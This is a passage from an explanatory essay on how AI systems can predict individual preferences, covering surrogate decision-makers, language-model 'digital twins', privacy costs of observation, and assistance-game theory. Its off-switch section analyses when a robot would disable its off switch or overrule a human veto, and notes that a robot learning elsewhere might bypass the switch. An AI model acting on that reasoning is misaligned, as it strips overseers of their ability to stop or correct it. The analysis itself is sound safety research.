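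The evidence on that last finding, which seems to contradict the experiment with couples, is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate on average. It also lists a 1997 study in which surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient talk about their values. The couples had also discussed the exact statements they would have to predict, whereas a family conversation about dying may never cover ventilators or feeding tubes. Such a conversation may still make relatives feel better informed. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 paper about older couples, reports that these discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know what the patient would want.

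Relatives may also predict poorly because they aren't trying to choose as the patient would. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review in which family members became more accurate when researchers specifically told them to decide as the patient would. This is some evidence against Eyal and colleagues' result. But the instruction may have changed the relatives' aim rather than improved their insight, since the same paper cites a survey in which 78% of surrogates put the patient's wellbeing ahead of the patient's preferences.

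Even 68% may overstate how much relatives know about the individual. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients imagined having a stroke and said whether they would want a drug that dissolves clots. Their surrogates predicted the answer correctly 96% of the time, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.18 in this scenario, on a scale where zero is chance-level agreement and one is perfect agreement.

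Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule in place of the surrogate, which predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and refuse it otherwise. The rule matched 78.5% of patients' choices without using any information about the individual patient's character or values, and surrogates matched 78.4% in the same scenarios. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the scenarios involved familiar treatments and conditions. The rule and the surrogates may have been wrong about different patients, in which case combining them could do better than either alone.

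A more refined version would be a computer program called a *patient preference predictor*. A doctor would enter the patient's condition, age, religion and other characteristics, and the program would report how many similar people want the treatment. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had served as surrogates supported the idea, although many felt that surrogates should have the final say. A personalised predictor would also use what the patient had said, written and chosen while well. To improve on the group average, it would have to detect from those records how the patient differs from similar people. Researchers have mostly tested whether models can do this by studying healthy volunteers, who can supply the correct answers.

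### Simulating a named person

A *digital twin*, in this kind of research, is a language model set up to answer questions as a particular person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer first talked to each person for about two hours about their childhood, work, money, relationships and hopes. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on subjects such as politics, religion and family, along with a personality test and some games played for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

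The researchers gave a model different kinds of information about each participant and had it answer the survey as that person. They withheld the answers it had to predict and dropped 27 questions that closely resembled ones from the interview. They first used GPT-4o (2024) and later repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5 (2026). The table shows how often each model chose the same answer as the person.

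| Information about the person | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics (age, race, politics and so on) | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Two-hour interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

Someone who always picked the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. The newer model did barely better than that when given a person's demographics, but scored 69.4% when given an interview with them. Much of this gain remained when Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript: the newer model's score fell only to 67.1%.

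People are not perfectly consistent either. After two weeks, participants gave the same answer as before 79.5% of the time. Researchers often report *normalised accuracy*, which divides the model's agreement with a person by the person's agreement with themselves:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy / person's own consistency

The newer model's normalised accuracy is 0.92 when it has both interview and survey answers. The often-quoted 85% from an earlier version of the study is also normalised. Such figures can make a twin look more personal than it is, because always picking the most common answer already scores 0.75. The completeness measure from the previous section is more informative here. It takes the most common answer as the baseline and people's own consistency as the best achievable result. The newer model covers about 5% of the distance between them with demographics, half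 with the interview and two-thirds with everything.

Even that calculation is generous, because a good predictor can match a person's answers more often than those answers match each other. If someone would answer "yes" to a question four times out of five, depending on the day, two of their answers would match only 68% of the time, but a predictor that always predicts "yes" would be right 80% of the time. The highest possible accuracy on the survey may therefore be above 79.5%, by an unknown amount.

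The results were much worse for games in which participants decided, for instance, how much money to share with a stranger or whether to cooperate with a partner who might not. The interviews and survey answers did not improve the model's predictions, and no version of the twin came closer to people's choices than guessing the average choice. A two-hour interview about someone's life apparently reveals more about what they will say in a survey than about what they will do with money, which matters for an assistant that spends money for its user.

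### Telling people apart

A twin can score well by predicting what most people would answer. To see whether twins capture what is distinctive about each person, researchers check whether the people who gave higher answers to a question have twins that also gave higher answers. They measure this with a correlation, which is 1 if the twins' answers rise exactly in line with the people's and 0 if there is no such relation.

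*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested how well "digital twins", AI models that each simulate a specific person, predicted that person's responses in 19 studies. The 164 outcomes included how likely someone was to share an article or apply for a job. Twins given a person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions had an average correlation of only about 0.20 with that person's responses. Twins given only demographic information reached about 0.15, so the hundreds of further answers added little.

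The mega-study measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.833. On this measure, the full twins scored 0.748, twins with demographics scored 0.746, and a model with no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of the model with no information about the person than to the person's own answers.

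A twin's correlation can improve while its accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only demographics might predict 3 for both. A model given more information might predict 3 and 5, which correctly identifies who feels less in control but is still one point off for each person. A correct ranking is of some use to a market researcher comparing customers, but an assistant with only one user needs that user's actual answer.

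The mega-study's result looks much worse than Park and colleagues', partly because the two measured different things. Park and colleagues counted matching answers, which a model can often get right by knowing what is common. The mega-study's questions were also less closely related to the information the twins had. More than half of the 500 answers came from personality tests, while the new questions covered topics like hiring algorithms and online advertising. As Park and colleagues point out, an interview about fashion won't help much in predicting someone's exercise habits. Some of the mega-study's low correlation must also arise because some people would have answered differently on another day.

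Other data give better results. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 people from a German household survey that has run for 41 years and has more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. The best correlation was 0.59, on 183 questions held back from the same survey. Accuracy and correlation rose as the models were given more answers, but the last quarter of the answers added less than earlier ones.

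### More reasoning with the same evidence

In the twin studies, different models can work from an identical record.

Longer reasoning by the same model has so far made little difference. Park and colleagues tested several effort settings for Claude Opus 5.5 on 64 participants. The model produced about 12 times as much text per call at the maximum setting as at medium, but scored 72.4% at both. Kinzinger and Hartmann found a small benefit from reasoning. When they switched on a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, their twins became better at telling people apart but no more accurate.

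Newer models don't always predict better. In the mega-study, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and models from DeepSeek did no better overall than GPT-4.1. In Park and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-4o by about four points, whatever information the models had about the person. More information about the person helped more than a newer model did. GPT-4o given an interview with the person scored five points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 given the person's demographics, although Claude Opus 5.5 was far more capable in general.

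The four-point gain supports the weak-reasoning diagnosis, but it may have little to do with understanding individuals. Adding the interview to demographics was worth 9.4 points to GPT-4o and 9.0 points to Claude Opus 5.5. If the newer model had been better at finding clues in what people said, the interview should have been worth more to it. It seems instead to have had a better idea of how Americans in general answer the survey. (The comparison isn't perfect, because GPT-4o also worked from a more elaborate prompt.)

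A model can have the right evidence and still fail to use it, so missing information may not be the main obstacle, despite the findings above. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, August 2026) shows this in predictions of whether people would buy each of 40 products, such as fruit juice, at a stated price. The predictions used the same collection of survey answers as the mega-study.

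The researchers had an AI system look for parts of the survey that might be relevant to purchases. It proposed six traits, but only two improved the predictions in a trial on 20 people and 20 products. These were reluctance to spend money and dislike of common brands, which together drew on seven survey answers. The system then compared ways of combining the two traits and chose a short written rule. Under this rule, reluctance to spend lowers the predicted chance of a purchase, especially if the product isn't a necessity, and dislike of common brands counts only when the brand is clearly a common one.

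The researchers then ran the test on 30 new people and the other 20 products. The participants had answered the purchase questions on two occasions, so each prediction was scored against both sets of answers. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, got 57% and 56% right when given a person's whole survey history, and 62% and 63% right when given only the seven answers and the rule. For example, one person who had said they avoided mainstream brands also said they would not buy a pack of supermarket-brand chicken wings. The model wrongly predicted a purchase from the full history, but correctly predicted no purchase from the seven answers and the rule.

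Seven answers taken from a survey history cannot contain more information about the person than the whole history (the data-processing inequality), so the small model's errors with the full history came partly from poor reasoning. Deng and colleagues also gave the full history to three other models, including the larger GPT-5.4. These three scored between 59% and 61%, and none did detectably better than the small model with its seven answers. The test had only 600 cases, too few to show that they did worse.

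The method has not yet worked beyond shopping. When Deng and colleagues applied it to a set of questions about cognitive biases, the traits they selected did not detectably improve predictions over knowing nothing about the person. Even for purchases, its score of about 62% is well below 85%, the rate at which people gave the same answer on both occasions. A simple statistical model did better with the same two traits, so the written rule did not use all the information in them. It is unknown how much of the remaining gap better reasoning could close.

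### What observation can replace

All the information the twins used came from people's answers to questions. An assistant that works on someone's computer can also observe what they do there. It might see which restaurant pages a user opens and closes, what they put in a shopping basket and later remove, or how they rewrite an email before sending it. Without asking any questions, a program could use these events to build a *user model*, a running set of estimates of what the user is like and wants.

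Records like these could help most where people's descriptions of themselves are of little use. Park and colleagues suggest that observed behaviour might remedy their twins' failure at the money games. They cite earlier work in which a model given a record of someone's everyday computer use, collected with consent, predicted that person's later behaviour accurately and with well-calibrated confidence. Such calibration would help an assistant decide when to ask, which the couples in Eyal and colleagues' experiment could not judge.

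Records of what a person has written do not always help a model predict their answers. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 and three open models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts did not consistently make the models' answers more accurate, and longer collections of posts did not reliably help. When given a person's actual personality scores instead, GPT-4 produced answers that fit them fairly well, so it could use a description of someone's character but could not reliably derive one from their posts. The models were fairly old, and a newer one might infer more from the same posts. The posts may also contain little evidence of what people are like.

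Observation works best for habits. If the woman in the restaurant example always closes the menu pages of noisy bars, her assistant does not need to ask whether she likes them. With access to her screen, it may even see an email about the job abroad, but it would not learn from the email about her unspoken plan to tell her partner on Friday.

The email also shows how this method reduces privacy. If the assistant asks about Friday, it learns one fact, and she can see what it is asking and refuse to answer. To learn the same fact by observation, it has to record much that has nothing to do with dinner, such as her bank balance, her medical searches and messages from friends who never agreed to take part. She cannot easily tell which of these it has used. If the assistant books a quiet corner and mentions the job, she may well feel that it should not have known, even though the booking is exactly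 what she wanted.

Once stored, the record can be stolen, subpoenaed or used for another purpose. Park and colleagues let other researchers apply for the participants' survey answers with names removed, but have not released the interviews or the twins built from them. A continuous log of someone's computer use would reveal far more than a two-hour interview. Companies may not need to collect new data. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose the German survey because it resembles the mixed records firms already have on their customers, so a firm could build a twin of a customer from details the customer gave it for other reasons.

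An assistant can reduce the intrusion by keeping the record on the user's own device, leaving out certain apps or deleting the raw data after drawing its conclusions. Each of these measures also removes some of the evidence that would let it avoid asking questions. Keeping a record may be worthwhile for a preference that comes up every day, such as how someone likes their emails worded, but a short question is much less intrusive when the choice is about a single dinner.

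### Information about one person and about people in general

The two diagnoses are hardest to tell apart when a model improves by learning about other people. Park and colleagues tested an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 69.0% when given a person's interview and survey answers. They then trained it on other participants' interviews and those participants' answers to the questions it would be tested on. Given the same material about the person as before, the trained model scored 75.2%, higher than the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 given that material.

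The model may have improved because it reasoned better about the same interview, or because it had learned from the answers of hundreds of other people with similar stories. The rule about spending and brands is ambiguous in the same way, because the system developed it from other shoppers' decisions. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by giving a stronger model the same training examples, but the published comparisons don't do this.

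It matters more to the user whether she has to supply anything herself. The trained model predicted people better without needing anything more from them, because the extra information came from others. The same would be true of a gain from fixing weak reasoning. Only missing information about this particular person calls for asking her a question or observing her more closely.

Park and colleagues give a rough idea of how large that gap can be. They had a model check 200 participants' interview transcripts against the survey. Participants had stated the answer to about one question in ten, and the transcripts gave some basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For the other half, a twin had to rely on what people in general would say, even after a two-hour conversation. A model that reasons better might find clues to those answers that the checking model missed.

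These surveys are also an easier test than an assistant's daily work in one respect. They mostly ask about attitudes and circumstances that change little in two weeks, so old evidence remains useful. What someone wants for dinner on Friday can change within an hour. None of the twin studies tested such short-lived wants, so 73% accuracy on a social survey doesn't show how often an assistant would book the right restaurant.

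## Why uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask

The best digital twins still get about a quarter of a person's survey answers wrong, so an assistant that acts on its predictions alone will often make mistakes. A fixed rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" ignores how much a mistake would matter. An assistant following it would interrupt someone over the colour of the napkins, but would book a flight without asking even if there was a 5% chance that it was to the wrong country. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley proposed an approach that needs no such rule. The machine's aim is to get a person what she wants, but it starts out uncertain about what that is. If it chooses the actions that best serve this aim, it will sometimes ask.

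### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a mathematical model that researchers now call an *assistance game*. It has two players, a human and a robot, though the "robot" may be a program without a body. The game consists of:

- the states the world can be in, and the probability of each next state given what both players do
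- the actions open to the human and the actions open to the robot
- a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants and which only the human can see
- a reward function r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which measures how good it is for the human if she does a_H and the robot does a_R in state s
- the starting probabilities of the states and of the possible values of θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

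At each step, both players see the state, choose an action and see what the other one did. They receive the same reward, and both try to make the expected total as large as possible:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The robot cannot see θ, so it has to choose its actions based on the states and actions it has seen so far. In the restaurant example, θ is the kind of dinner the woman wants. The assistant's actions include every booking it could make and every message it could send her, and her actions include typing a reply.

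Sharing someone's reward is different from sharing their tastes. A robot that watches a man make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for him, but not to want coffee itself. In an assistance game, the robot's aim stays fixed, and only its estimate of θ changes.

These definitions can give the assistant a reason to ask. Suppose it sends the woman a question instead of booking a table. The question earns no reward at that step, and the game has no separate bonus for learning. But she knows θ and shares the assistant's goal, so her best move is to reply truthfully. Her reply changes the assistant's probabilities and makes its next booking more likely to be right. The reward for that booking counts towards the same total, so asking is part of the best plan if the better booking adds more reward than the delay takes away.

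The human also has a reason to volunteer information. Suppose she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she likes staples slightly better. Considering only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would take the two staples as a sign that she prefers staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This choice loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

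### The value of information

To decide whether to ask, the assistant needs to know the question's *value of information*, which is how much better the best available action is expected to turn out if the person answers first. Let U(a) be the utility of action a, which is uncertain because the want is uncertain, and let x be the answer:

value of information = E_x[ max_a E[U(a) | x] ] − max_a E[U(a)]

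The term on the right is what the assistant expects to achieve if it acts now and has to pick one action to cover everything the person might want. The term on the left is what it expects to achieve if it waits for the answer and then picks the best action for it.

A free, truthful answer never lowers expected utility. To prove this, let a* be the best action without an answer. Whatever she replies, the assistant can still choose a*, so for every answer x

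max_a E[U(a) | x] ≥ E[U(a*) | x]

Now average both sides over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities:

E_x[ max_a E[U(a) | x] ] ≥ E_x[ E[U(a*) | x] ] = E[U(a*)] = max_a E[U(a)]

The first equals sign holds because the assistant's expectations after hearing the answer average to its expectation before hearing it. The value of information is therefore zero or more.

The value of asking is zero if a* would still be a best action after every possible answer. For example, asking about the woman's news has no value if the assistant would book the quiet corner table whatever she answered.

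The value is also zero if the assistant cannot learn more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that can no longer learn about θ does best by acting as though θ equaled its average estimate, at least when it acts alone. Uncertainty therefore gives a machine a reason to behave differently only when the machine can reduce that uncertainty before it acts.

The proof also assumes that the assistant interprets answers correctly. If the woman sometimes replies carelessly and the assistant knows how often, it can give her replies less weight, and asking still does no harm on average. If it takes her careless replies at face value, asking can leave her worse off than guessing.

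### What one question is worth

Suppose the assistant is choosing between two restaurants and is 70% sure which one the woman wants. The right booking is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth −10. If it books the likelier restaurant at once, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4. If it asks first and she answers truthfully, it always makes the right booking and gets 10. Asking therefore raises its expected utility by 6.

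| How sure the assistant is | Right booking | Wrong booking | Book now | Book after an answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | −10 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 95% | 10 | −10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 95% | 100 | −100 | 90 | 100 | 10 |

With two possible wants, the value of asking is the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong multiplied by the difference in value between a right booking and a wrong one. In the higher-stakes case, where that difference is 200, asking is worth 0.05 × 200 = 10 when the assistant is 95% sure. An assistant that is nearly certain about a wedding venue can therefore have more reason to ask than one that is quite unsure about a weekday lunch.

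This is why a fixed threshold such as "ask below 90%" works badly. If an interruption counts as a loss of 2 for the woman, the assistant should ask when it is 70% sure. When it is 95% sure, it should book straight away if the stakes are low but ask if they are high. A threshold on expected information gain, which is how much the assistant expects its beliefs to change, fails in the same way because the gain is about 0.29 bits in both 95% cases.

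### A veto is also an answer

A machine can ask someone a question by announcing what it is about to do and waiting for a reply. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the most extreme case, in which the person replies by switching the machine off. The paper addresses the worry that a machine with a fixed goal would have a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

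In their game, a robot is considering an action whose utility to the human, U, may be good or bad. It can act at once, which is worth U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the human its plan and wait, and she then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. If she is rational, she lets it go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of U with all the negative values replaced by zero. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between that and the better of its other two options:

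Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the value-of-information formula again, with going ahead and doing nothing as the two actions and the human's decision as the answer. The incentive is therefore never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad, even if it is highly confident that the plan is good.

In the restaurant case, suppose the assistant is 70% sure of its choice and shows the woman the booking before confirming it. She approves it if it is right and cancels it if it is wrong, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Booking at once is worth 4, so her veto is worth 3. The question was worth 6, because her answer would let the assistant book the other restaurant if it had guessed wrong, whereas a veto would leave her with no table.

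The machine has this incentive only if the human's decision carries information. Suppose lightning, instead of a person, switched the machine off 30% of the time. Waiting would then be worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, which is less than 4, so the machine would do better to disable the switch. A person's decision can also be useful later. If someone turns a robot off in a panic, the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do was very bad and avoid doing it next time.

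People fall somewhere between a perfect judge and a bolt of lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. Suppose the woman makes the wrong decision one time in ten, cancelling a good booking or approving a bad one. When the assistant is 70% sure, waiting for her is worth 6 and still beats booking at once, which is worth 4. When it is 95% sure, waiting is worth 8.5 and booking at once is worth 9, so the assistant should overrule its own safeguard and book. The paper derives a general version of this trade-off for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

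Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises as the plan gets better. P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has a reason to wait if it is uncertain enough, and her decisions depend closely enough on the quality of the plan, that the benefit of waiting outweighs the loss from being overruled at random.

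Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach similar conclusions from a model in which the robot first estimates a human's utilities from a set of choices she sends it. The robot always defers to a fully rational human. When the human makes mistakes, it can remain under her supervision only if it tracks the uncertainty in its estimates instead of relying on a single best guess.

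Developers who try to make a machine safe by making it extremely unsure of itself may also make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait, but the robot could no longer tell which plans were worth proposing. It lost more usefulness when it had more plans to choose from. It served the human best when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

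The off-switch game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. A robot that could learn about U in other ways might disable the switch, gather the evidence and then decide for itself. The robot would also lose its incentive to defer if it were no longer uncertain about U, which researchers call the problem of fully updated deference.

### Learning while acting

Chatbot developers have mostly used another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Most of the learning about what people want happens before a user talks to the chatbot.

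*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire et al., 2020) compares assistance games with methods that learn a reward first and optimise it afterwards. It argues that a machine gains several abilities when it learns and acts in the same process, including the ability to make plans that depend on answers it does not have yet. Suppose a robot has to bake a pie for a woman who is at work and cannot reply, and it does not know which filling she wants. If it had to finish learning before it started baking, it could only wait or guess. In an assistance game, it can make the crust, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling when she comes home.

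The robot can also wait to ask a question until the answer matters. It does not need to know how she likes to dispose of rotten apples unless it finds some. A method that learns the whole reward in advance can't predict which of her preferences will be relevant, so it may ask about situations that never arise. Finally, the robot can learn from what she does in the kitchen as well as from what she says. If she starts taking out the ingredients for a cake, it doesn't need to ask whether she wants a pie.

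This flexibility makes the robot's problem harder to solve. Shah and colleagues show that, once the human's way of behaving is fixed, the robot faces a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. This is a planning problem in which the planner cannot observe part of the situation, here what the human wants. The robot has to plan what to do for each combination of situation and belief it might reach, and there are soon too many combinations to calculate an exact solution.

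### A builder's assistant in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a far larger one, in which it helps a player build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Only the player can see the outline of the house. The building site measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. If they were all equally likely, it would take over 1,300 yes-or-no questions to identify the right one. The assistant can help because real houses are much more regular than random arrangements of blocks. It needs to know little about the plan to dig the foundation, but a lot to add the final decorations.

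Both players score 1 point for each block that either of them places or removes correctly and lose 1 for each mistake. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that adjusts behaviour according to the score. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, and the score also depended on the human player's actions, so the assistant got very little useful feedback on its own actions.

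AssistanceZero, an extension of the chess program AlphaZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and outputs a probability for each type of block at each position in the finished house, a prediction of the player's next action, a set of promising moves for the assistant, and an estimate of the total reward still to come. During training, the program uses these outputs to simulate many possible continuations, picks a move, and updates the network based on what happened.

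Training took far more games than people could play, so Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated player. They recorded 18 games by five people. A model that only imitated the recordings predicted individual moves well but built too slowly, completing 41% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for the people. A model trained only to score points completed 99% but moved nothing like a person. A model that combined imitation with planning completed 75% and predicted people's moves nearly as well as pure imitation did.

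The researchers compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by imitation, which had learned to predict a player's moves from 10,000 simulated games and then practised copying an expert human helper. Sixteen people each built a house alone, with the expert and with each assistant, in varying order. They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Share of the house the assistant built, with a simulated player | Blocks the simulated player placed or broke | Average rating from 16 people |
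|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Imitation | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than they did alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built a wall one block too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it often removed others too. The comparison with the imitation assistant probably favors AssistanceZero somewhat, because the imitation assistant had only about nine games of expert help to copy. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human feedback, because that method does not fit easily into a game with two players.

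AssistanceZero can't ask questions in words because the game doesn't allow it, so it mostly observes the player and infers what they want. Corrections come closest to asking, since the assistant acts on a guess, the player objects, and the objection resolves its uncertainty about many other blocks. The study gives good evidence that a machine can handle uncertainty about a very large number of possible goals, but it doesn't test whether such a machine would ask good questions.

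### What the argument assumes

In an assistance game, the human knows θ from the start. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) dropped this assumption in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* and studied a robot that helps someone who is still learning what she likes by trying things. Asking her is less useful, since she may not know the answer yet. Even someone who knows her tastes may be unable to compare two options that are good in different ways. Benavoli and colleagues show that if she has to choose anyway, she may choose differently on different days, and the machine will mistake this for carelessness.

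The argument also assumes that she answers sincerely. This is reasonable within the game, where both players receive the same reward. Benavoli and colleagues prove for their own version that the human gains nothing by lying. But outside the game, the assistant may belong to a company whose interests differ from hers. If a travel company's assistant asks a customer for the most she would pay for a hotel, she has good reason to name a lower figure. Here the assumption of a shared goal fails, so the assistant cannot assume that her answers are sincere.

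Finally, the machine needs an accurate model of how people behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational a simulated robot expected its teacher to be. It did best when it expected her to be fairly good at pursuing her goals. When it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from watching her, and when it expected perfection, it could not tell apart the many goals that would have led to the same behaviour. In the Minecraft study, the assistants trained with unrealistically efficient players were the least helpful to other simulated players.

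Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a robot's wrong model of a person takes away her control. Two toy blocks are stacked, and the human and the robot will each add one more. In shape A both new blocks go at the side, while in shape B one goes at the side and one on top. The human wants shape A, but the robot starts out 80% sure that she wants B. She puts a block at the side.

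Suppose the robot assumes she acts as she would if building alone. Someone building A would always start at the side, and someone building B would do so half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A rises only from 20% to 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. She could not have prevented this, because starting on top would also have been wrong for A.

A robot that assumes she is trying to inform it reasons differently. If she had wanted B, starting on top would have been clearer, since only B has a block there. She started at the side, so the robot concludes that she wants A. With this robot, she can get either shape, whatever it believed beforehand. The reasoning works only if she chooses her moves to inform the robot, or happens to make the same moves anyway. If the robot could ask "A or B?", neither would need to reason so carefully about the other.

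### Why assistance games are still rare

Lawrence Chan, the first author of *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, concluded in 2026 that assistance games had never really caught on. By 2022, developers had settled on training a reward model on human preferences and optimising it, which is cruder because no human acts alongside the machine. Chan thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and that the theory produced few useful insights.

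In his own project, the difficulty comes from how many probabilities the robot has to track. In an ordinary assistance game, it tracks one for each thing the human might want. If the human is also unsure what she wants, it has to track one for each thing she might *believe* about what she wants, which is a much larger set. Chan's team gave up calculating exact solutions for most of their examples and instead trained a neural network to find good ones.

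Researchers have made the calculations much easier since 2016. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) makes the problem exponentially less complex by using the fact that the human already knows θ. The method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational. Lazarski and Fisac say it was still too slow for a robot to use while helping someone. They identify a class of games that a robot can solve about as quickly as if it already knew the goal. In these games, as in the example with the blocks, the human can reveal any goal with her first move without giving anything up. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only on that example, with simulated players.

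*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who interact many times, where the assistant sees only what the human does. Its measure of the assistant's performance is *assistance regret*, the gap between what the pair achieved and what the best joint strategy in hindsight would have achieved. The paper gives the first provably efficient learning methods for this setting. It also proves that guaranteeing more than about 63% of the best possible result is computationally hard unless the two players can coordinate in some further way, for example by sharing a string of random numbers.

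These results answer part of Chan's criticism. AssistanceZero in particular shows that a very large assistance game can be solved well enough to help real people. But it was scored against an exact plan of each house, and no such plan exists for what a person wants from a general-purpose assistant. Chan's criticism also applies more to the full game than to the reason for asking. An assistant can work out that a question about Friday is worth 6 without solving a POMDP. It needs only a few probabilities and a rough idea of the stakes, although those can be wrong too.

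Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could train a chatbot with an assistance game. Each message would count as an action, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Current training often rewards single responses, which gives a chatbot little reason to ask questions. Because this game would reward the outcome of the whole conversation, Laidlaw and colleagues expect the assistant to learn to ask clarifying questions, especially about tasks too complicated to describe in a message or two. How well those questions suited real users would depend on how closely the simulated user resembled them.

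## Whether the reason to ask survives as the machine learns

In an assistance game, a machine has a reason to ask only while it can still learn what the person wants. Michael Cohen concludes in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (2019) that uncertainty is the wrong measure of how cautious a machine will be.

Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to love or hate a green living room. Painting it is worth 12 if she loves it and −10 if she hates it, and not painting is worth 0. The painter is free only today, and the owner is on a long flight. The robot expects to learn nothing more before it must decide, so it has the room painted, for an expected value of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−10) = 1. Now suppose she will land in time to answer a message. Asking first is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6, so the robot waits. It is equally uncertain in both cases, and waits in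 the second only because it expects an answer.

Cohen suggests replacing uncertainty with *expected information gain*, which is how far an agent expects its beliefs to move when new evidence arrives:

expected information gain = E[ D(later beliefs ‖ current beliefs) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how badly the current beliefs approximate the later ones. If the want stays the same, the expected gain equals the expected fall in entropy. A machine that starts with 20 bits of uncertainty about a fixed want therefore cannot expect to gain more than 20 bits about it in total, so the gain it expects from each further day must eventually shrink towards zero. Cohen thinks this happens quickly. Rohin Shah, first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, objected that the theorem Cohen cites covers only the long run and doesn't establish how fast the gain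 shrinks.

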